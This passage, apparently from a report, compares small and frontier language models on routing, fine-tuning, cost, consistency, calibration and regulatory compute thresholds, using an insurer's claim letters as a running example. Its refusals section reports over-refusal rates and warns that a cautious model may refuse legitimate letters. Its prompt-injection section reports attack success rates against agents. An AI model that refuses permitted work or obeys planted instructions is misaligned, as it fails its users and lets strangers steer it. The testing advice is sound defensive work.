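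Giving a router more information about each question doesn't always improve its choices. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) used 120 questions from LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, to compare a router that used only the question's category with one that used additional features. The routers made the same choices at both accuracy targets where they could be compared, so the extra features saved nothing. Haiku, the best single model on the development questions, got 59 percent of the test questions right, about the same as choosing a model at random.

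A perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one, would have reached 80 percent. Such figures can exaggerate what routing could achieve. If two models each get 59 percent right and their errors are independent, at least one is right 83 percent of the time, but some of those successes are lucky guesses that no router could predict. Running each model several times per question would show how much of the difference between them is repeatable.

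### Handing over an agent's task

Escalation is more complicated for agents, because a finished attempt may already have used dozens of calls. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) compared several ways for a weaker agent to get help from a stronger model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The weaker model alone cost $11.48 per run, FrugalGPT cost $22.61 and RouteLLM cost $25.03. AutoMix, in which a small model checks its own answers before escalating, cost $59.68 and used 2.7 times as many tokens as the weaker model alone. The formula s + qL still works for an agent only if L includes everything the large model has to reread.

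Switching back and forth between models also wastes cached text, because one model can't reuse another's. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, compared two of its own routing methods on 21 command-line tasks with the same set of models. The newer method solved 14 tasks for $9.78 and the older one solved 11 for $14.06, though a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. The newer method also had a higher rate of cache reads, 87 percent against 82, which the company attributes to switching models less often.

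An agent can also switch to a larger model partway through a task, before the small one has wasted many steps. In *TACIT-Switch* (2026), a model with 4 or 9 billion parameters starts the task, and a 27-billion-parameter model can take over permanently from the current state. The system learns when to switch using training tasks that the small model failed and the large one completed. An offline teacher uses the records of both attempts to mark where the small model should have handed over. *TACIT-Switch* then uses separate tasks to select the most successful switching rule that costs at most 80 or 90 percent as much as using the large model throughout. These cost figures exclude the teacher's work.

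### The banking experiment

Developers can combine prompting and routing. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a December experiment on a banking benchmark. Different models can fail in different ways with the same prompt, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each one. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on held-out tasks and the full inference cost for three budget settings. The 7 percent in the title excludes the developer's time, which may be the largest expense. That expense may recur with each change of model because prompts transfer only partly.

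The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with a scoring program, but a bank may not discover for weeks that an agent gave a customer the wrong answer. The insurer, by contrast, can use old claim records that clerks have corrected as labels. Without such labels, a developer can't tell which failures the instructions should address, or whether the larger model is getting the right cases.

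### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can make a small model much more accurate on a narrow task than a frontier model given a plain prompt. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned small models for relation extraction on up to 200,000 labeled examples. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and states how they are related, for example as a person and their birthplace. The table gives average F1 scores on seven general benchmarks.

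| Model | Fine-tuned | Solved examples in prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Yes | 2 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Yes | 0 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 0.662 |

In the main comparison, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.83 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69, but Qwen had two solved examples in its prompt and GPT-5.4 had none. When the researchers trained and tested Qwen without examples, its lead shrank from 13.5 points to 2.1. The larger Llama model still led by 12.8 points without examples, so fine-tuning helped, but Qwen's advantage depended heavily on the examples.

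GPT-5.4 also ran without reasoning. It received a list of the permitted labels but no guidance on how the datasets' creators applied them, which the fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of cases. The scoring program accepted only exact matches. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 with definitions, examples and reasoning, and a user would need those results to choose between the two approaches.

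It also leaves out the cost of labeling the training data. Training each of the smallest models took only about 16 hours on one gaming graphics card. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between the fine-tuned models may not be repeatable. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much older kind of language model with 125 million parameters, separately on each benchmark, and it averaged 0.826. For a task with a fixed list of answers, the insurer may not need a text-generating model.

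Fine-tuning can make a model more dependent on its prompt. Models with under a billion parameters averaged 0.778 when trained and tested with two examples in the prompt. Tested without the examples, the same models averaged 0.373, well below the 0.647 of models trained without any. The prompt's layout should therefore be the same in use as in training. But the fine-tuned models scored 3.2 points higher on average when the prompt omitted the list of labels, so fine-tuning can make some instructions unnecessary.

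Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, tested both prompting and fine-tuning at Airbnb for detecting content that breaks the company's rules on transparent pricing. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples raised the F1 score of a small Gemma 4 model from 0.563 to 0.902. They also replaced the usual 400-word prompt with a 2,700-word one that included worked examples and common false alarms. With the longer prompt, commercial text-generating models gained one to three points and roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The models fast enough for the job gained only modestly, and a large gap remained.

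For this task, prompting could bring a frontier model up to the fine-tuned model's accuracy but could not do the same for a small model. The scoring slightly favored the fine-tuned model, because Gibson and Elmalaha reported its F1 at the best possible cutoff, while most commercial models gave only a yes or no. The fine-tuned model's clearest advantage was speed. Airbnb needed an answer within 200 milliseconds, and it took 35 on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900.

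The 1 percent in the title includes the cost of running the models but not of labeling data or training. At October 2026 prices, Gibson and Elmalaha found that the commercial models were cheaper than a rented graphics card below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. Even 15 a minute is 21,600 a day, far more than the insurer's 500 letters. The insurer might avoid renting a card by running a very small model on an ordinary computer, which Christou and Tsoumakas estimate would take about 0.2 seconds to handle a short request. It would still have to retrain the model when its categories changed, whereas with prompting it can edit the glossary.

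### How soon small models catch up

A newer small model may reach the required accuracy without any engineering. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a model that fits on one high-end gaming graphics card (under $2,500) takes to match an earlier frontier model. The researchers fitted a line to each group's best scores over time and measured the average time gap between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
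|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 percent in July 2025. The lag on real work may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. The data end in August 2025, and the calculation assumes models compressed to about four bits per parameter and fairly short texts.

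More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on December 3 at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Small models probably take longer to catch up, so 6 to 12 months remains a reasonable guess for models that run on a personal computer. A user who needs only mid-tier accuracy may not have to wait.

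### When waiting beats engineering

Engineering is worthwhile if its benefit, over the months before a newer model replaces it, exceeds its cost:

monthly saving × months until replacement > cost of building and maintaining the system

Suppose the insurer uses the large model now and could, with enough work, make the small one equally accurate. At 500 letters a day, or about 15,000 a month, switching would save $230 a month. If a new small model does as well with a plain prompt in 6 to 12 months, the insurer will have saved $1,400 to $2,800 by then. That easily covers a $200 prompt but not a month of a developer's time. An insurer with a hundred times as many letters would save $140,000 to $280,000 and could justify a cascade or a fine-tuned model.

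Falling prices shrink the saving further. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The insurer spends $720 a quarter on the large model. If the price of that accuracy fell by 47 percent every quarter and the insurer always switched to the cheapest model that was good enough, its total future bill would be:

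$720 + $720 × 0.53 + $720 × 0.53² + … = $720 / 0.47 ≈ $1,530

Engineering could not save more than that. The calculation assumes a fixed number of letters and leaves out the cost of testing each new model. Prices for the insurer's task may also fall more slowly than those on Roodman's benchmarks.

The insurer can wait for a better small model without accepting more errors. Until one arrives, it should use the large model, which already costs less than the small one once corrections are included, or a cascade that has passed its tests.

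Some weaknesses will outlast several generations of small models. In the tests described earlier, Li found almost no growth in the number of obscure facts that a model of a given size knows, so an insurer whose model lacks such facts should add retrieval now. It is also worth labeling letters and writing a scoring program now, so the insurer can test a new model on the day it comes out.

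## Safety testing and rules when cheap prompting raises capability

A prompted small model can match a large one on average accuracy and still be riskier to use. It may answer the same letter differently on different days, refuse letters it should process, give wrong answers confidently, or follow instructions a stranger has planted in a document. The insurer has to test for each of these before switching models. The problem for safety testers and regulators is that a model that looks harmless with a plain prompt may become more capable once users improve the prompting.

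### Getting the same question right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a string of letters. Each task appears in four versions with different names or details. Each model answered every question six times.

If c of n runs are correct, the estimated chance that k tries would all be correct is:

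(number of ways to choose k from the c correct runs) / (number of ways to choose k from all n runs)

A model that gets a question right in five of six runs has 83 percent accuracy on it, but only a one-in-three chance of getting all four of four tries right. The strictest score requires four correct tries at each of the four versions, or 16 correct answers. The table gives results in percent, with each model at its highest tested effort setting.

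| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on one try but averaged 86 percent on the strictest measure. The small models fell much further. Haiku's gap behind Fable grew from 10 points to 32, and Luna's gap behind Astra grew from 23 points to 67.

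Much of that widening is arithmetic, since one error in 16 answers makes the whole group count as a failure. If Haiku's errors had fallen at random, its accuracy of 83.6 percent would have given it only a 6 percent chance of getting all 16 right. But it did far better because it made most of its mistakes on particular questions. The insurer can look for the kinds of letter its model keeps getting wrong and send those to a larger model or a clerk.

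These questions are harder for models than everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. More than half include an image, and misreading images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The insurer's letters are more like the arithmetic and rule-following questions. On the strictest measure for those questions, Haiku scored 70 percent and Fable 83 percent, while Luna scored 30 percent and Astra 98 percent. The smallest models made most of the slips in simple text procedures. In about a third of these slips, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer, a mismatch that code can sometimes catch.

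Kelly and colleagues gave the models no special instructions or tools, so the results don't show whether a better prompt makes a model more consistent. More reasoning often improved consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scored 35 percent on the strictest measure at low effort and 68 percent at its highest setting.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, seem to contradict these findings. They ran 15 models as agents on web research and customer-service tasks, five times per task, and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But their measure of consistency for each task is:

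(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails a task every time gets the top score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a weak model can score well on consistency. The insurer wants letters the model gets right every time, so Kelly and colleagues' measure suits it better. Larger models did have an advantage on other measures, generally coping better with rewording and faults, judging their own success more accurately, and breaking fewer rules.

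### Refusals

A model's size says little about what it refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Three models of about the same size behaved very differently:

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
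| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, refusal rates and unsafe-answer rates had almost no correlation, so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safer. Models from the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations, which suggests that the developer's safety training matters more than the number of parameters. The unsafe-answer rates are less certain than the refusal rates because they depended heavily on which model did the grading.

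*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that the number of parameters had no effect on how often models refused politically sensitive requests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, where the questions were harmless, the larger model refused more often. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of the time, and Haiku 5.5 0.1 percent.

An insurer that changes models should test refusals again, even if the new model is the same size. The letters it processes may describe arson, assault or a death in the house, and a cautious model might refuse to handle them. The insurer should also compare how the model treats different groups of customers, because Al Hasan and Biswas found that models often protected racial and religious groups well but gave more unsafe answers to prompts attacking people with disabilities.

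### Confidence that fits accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent, while accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent. The smallest models were therefore the most overconfident.

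A formula fitted to 200 labeled questions corrected most of the overconfidence. For example, it could turn a stated 95 percent into 35 percent if the model was usually wrong. But it couldn't make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shen measured how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the models scored between 47 and 66 percent.

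Other studies disagree about how model size affects the reliability of confidence estimates. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of one model stated about 99 percent confidence on average, while the 70-billion-parameter version was underconfident. On other measures of calibration, the effect of size depended on the task. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared nine ways of scoring confidence and found that small models ranked their answers as reliably as much larger ones.

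The disagreement may come partly from how confidence was measured, since Shen used only a number that the model wrote next to its answer. Even with that method, higher accuracy didn't guarantee a useful confidence score. Gemma 3 12B got 89 percent of the science questions right, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

Shen also looked for a confidence level above which a model could answer without a person checking, with a 95 percent guarantee that its error rate would stay below a chosen limit. Only 3 of 22 combinations of model and test had such a level when the limit was 20 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. These models are older and weaker than Haiku 5.5, but the insurer should still test any model's confidence on old claims before letting it decide which letters to pass to a clerk.

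### Malicious text in documents

Anyone can send the insurer a letter, and the letter could contain text meant to make the model do something the insurer never asked for. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability.

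*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average. This figure isn't comparable to the competition's, which counted an attack only if the agent took a harmful action and also concealed it. Spending limits in a test can also make a model look safer than it is. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was as low as 3.2 percent only because many of its runs hit the limit before they finished.

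These results mean that a large model's good record is little evidence of how well its replacement will resist attacks, though they don't establish that small models are always easier to attack. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on others too, while those that worked on weaker models rarely worked on the most resistant ones.

The insurer can also limit the damage by allowing the model only to fill in four fields and giving it no access to payments. A successful attack can then do little more than produce a false record, and code can compare the reporting date in that record with the insurer's own phone log.

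### A test plan before release

The insurer should decide what results it will accept before it sees any. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a limited trial, with stricter levels for systems that act without human review. Some mistakes are acceptable in a model that drafts records for a clerk but not in one that rejects claims by itself.

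1. Run 500 old letters five times each, with the settings planned for real use. Count the letters that the model gets right every time as well as the average. At the small model's price, this costs less than $2.
2. Reword some of the letters without changing the facts, and vary the layout and date formats. Compare accuracy before and after. If a model does the rewording, a person should check that the facts are still the same.
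3. Add unusual cases, such as letters with two policy numbers, no damage, distressing details or text addressed to the software. Also make the policy database fail now and then. Rabanser and colleagues simulated faults with a probability of 20 percent.
4. List every letter that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. A paired test can show whether the new system is worse overall, but someone still has to read the list, because ten wrong dates may matter more than fifty wrong damage categories.
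5. Run the new system alongside the old one without acting on its answers. Then give it a small share of real letters, with a clerk checking each record.
6. After release, check a random sample every week. Track refusals, "unknown" fields, replies that stop early and corrections by clerks, since a sudden change in any of them may reveal a fault before customers complain.
7. Repeat the first four steps after any change to the model, prompt, effort setting or surrounding code.

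A provider may change the model even if the customer does nothing. During Kelly and colleagues' project, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The insurer should record which model answers each request and rerun a small fixed test every day.

Rare errors need much larger tests. If a system makes no serious error on n randomly chosen letters, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below:

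1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 letters, that limit is 0.6 percent, or three wrongly dated claims a day at the insurer's volume. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the insurer needs to check about 3,000 letters and find no serious errors. That costs $1,500 at 50 cents per check, so it makes sense to reserve such a large test for the field where an error could lead the insurer to reject a valid claim.

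### Why a plain prompt can understate what a model can do

Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities needs a different score from the insurer, who needs every answer to be right. A person misusing a model may need only one good answer and can throw the rest away. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Luna had an 85 percent chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 61 percent chance of getting it right all four times. The 85 percent figure is the better guide to what Luna could do for someone who can recognize a good answer.

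Better prompting can raise the figure further after release. In the theory-of-mind tests, the best scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score, so a tester who used only the plain prompt would have greatly underestimated how well the model performs with that scaffold.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements. Let C be the amount of computation that went into training a model, and C′ the amount that a model of the same family would need to reach the improved score without the new technique. Then:

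compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model scores 60 percent with a plain prompt and 70 percent with a better one. If a similar model needs five times as much training computation to score 70 percent with the plain prompt, the better prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much more training compute would produce the same improvement as each technique. Chain-of-thought prompting was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many tests, and few-shot prompting to more than 26 times on one set of language tasks. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to more than 5 times. Prompting needed no extra training, and the techniques that did need some usually added less than 1 percent to the original training cost. These are rough estimates for older models. Many newer models reason without being prompted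 to, so part of the gain is already built in.

Compute-equivalent gain can mislead when a technique helps with only one kind of task. One combination of cleaner training data and majority voting had a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests, but the estimate for two broader science tests was only "more than 6". A model trained with 2,000 times the computation would be better at almost everything, while this one was mainly better at mathematics. In the theory-of-mind tests, a scaffold that answered every question with code would also have a large compute-equivalent gain, even though the model would contribute nothing.

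The calculation is also a substitution comparison, so it doesn't show what the larger model would do with the same help.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort to find a model's best performance. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for tests at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls on signatories to match what realistic misusers could elicit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recommended in 2024 that testers improve an agent on practice tasks and then check whether its remaining failures have an easy fix. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds agents around the models it tests and publishes its testing software.

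Testers can't be sure they have found the best prompt or scaffold, so their results may understate a model's ability. In one case, scaffolds that the same builder wrote for GPT-5.4-mini differed by 20 points. Reporting the best of many scores can overstate ability, so testers should measure the chosen scaffold on held-out tasks.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers take protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. For example, if later prompting might be worth a fivefold increase in training computation, a developer would act once a model's training computation was within a factor of five of that level. The right size of the buffer is hard to know because it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

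### Rules based on training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to its guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). On August 2, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

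Small open-weight models are usually well below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so training Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the threshold. A better prompt or scaffold doesn't add to that total, however much it improves the model's answers.

Critics argue that this makes the threshold a poor guide to risk. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much computation when answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the Act's threshold does not address computation used after training, and suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning could replace a hundredfold increase in training.

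That much computation is affordable for a single important task. Reading one letter with the insurer's small model costs $0.0007, so 10,000 times as much computation would cost $7 per letter, or $700,000 for 100,000 letters.

These conversions are only illustrations. As in the repeated-sampling tests, extra samples help little when the system can't identify a correct answer, so the critics' case is strongest for tasks with a reliable check, such as whether code runs.

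One reply is that the same methods help large models too. Suppose a scaffold improves every model's performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would then perform like an unaided model at the 10²⁵ threshold, and a model at the threshold would perform like an unaided one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The most capable models would still be those above the threshold, but some models below it would match unaided models above it. This matters if the aim is to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous task.

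Another reply is that many gains from cheap prompting are confined to one task, whereas the AI Act's threshold is for general-purpose models. A glossary of insurance terms, for example, makes a model better only at claims. This is reassuring about most business uses but less so about misuse, because a narrow improvement in a dangerous field could be enough to cause harm.

Defenders of thresholds also treat training computation as an imprecise measure of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it may be most useful for initially identifying models that need closer evaluation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes adjusting the rules for techniques that save training computation. For example, the EU rules would start to apply at 5 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵ when a developer expands an existing model.

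Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. A fixed threshold can be too low for ordinary large models and still miss a smaller model with a very good scaffold, so raising or lowering it would solve only one of the two problems.

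### Wider access and its risks

Cheap improvements to small models bring useful AI to people who can't pay for a frontier model or can't send their data to one. A small model can run without an internet connection, as the medical assistant in Zanzibar does, and a law firm or clinic can keep confidential records on its own computers.

Cheap improvements also help people with harmful aims. Davidson and colleagues point out that few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, but many more people can improve an existing one. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take back the copies or control the scaffolds that others build around them.

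Stricter thresholds would affect both groups. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that rules could also cover models above about 10²⁴ training operations if their developers trained them to benefit from extra computation when answering. Such a rule would cover Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers and runs on a good laptop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls a threshold of 10²⁴ the most cautious option but warns that it may impose unnecessary burdens.

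A more targeted approach would keep the threshold as a first filter and test selected smaller models for specific dangerous abilities, using strong scaffolds. The Commission could then use its power to designate individual models that fail, without placing the same duties on every developer of small models. This would not address ordinary mistakes, such as a wrongly rejected claim, because they depend on how a company uses the model. The company's own release tests have to catch those.
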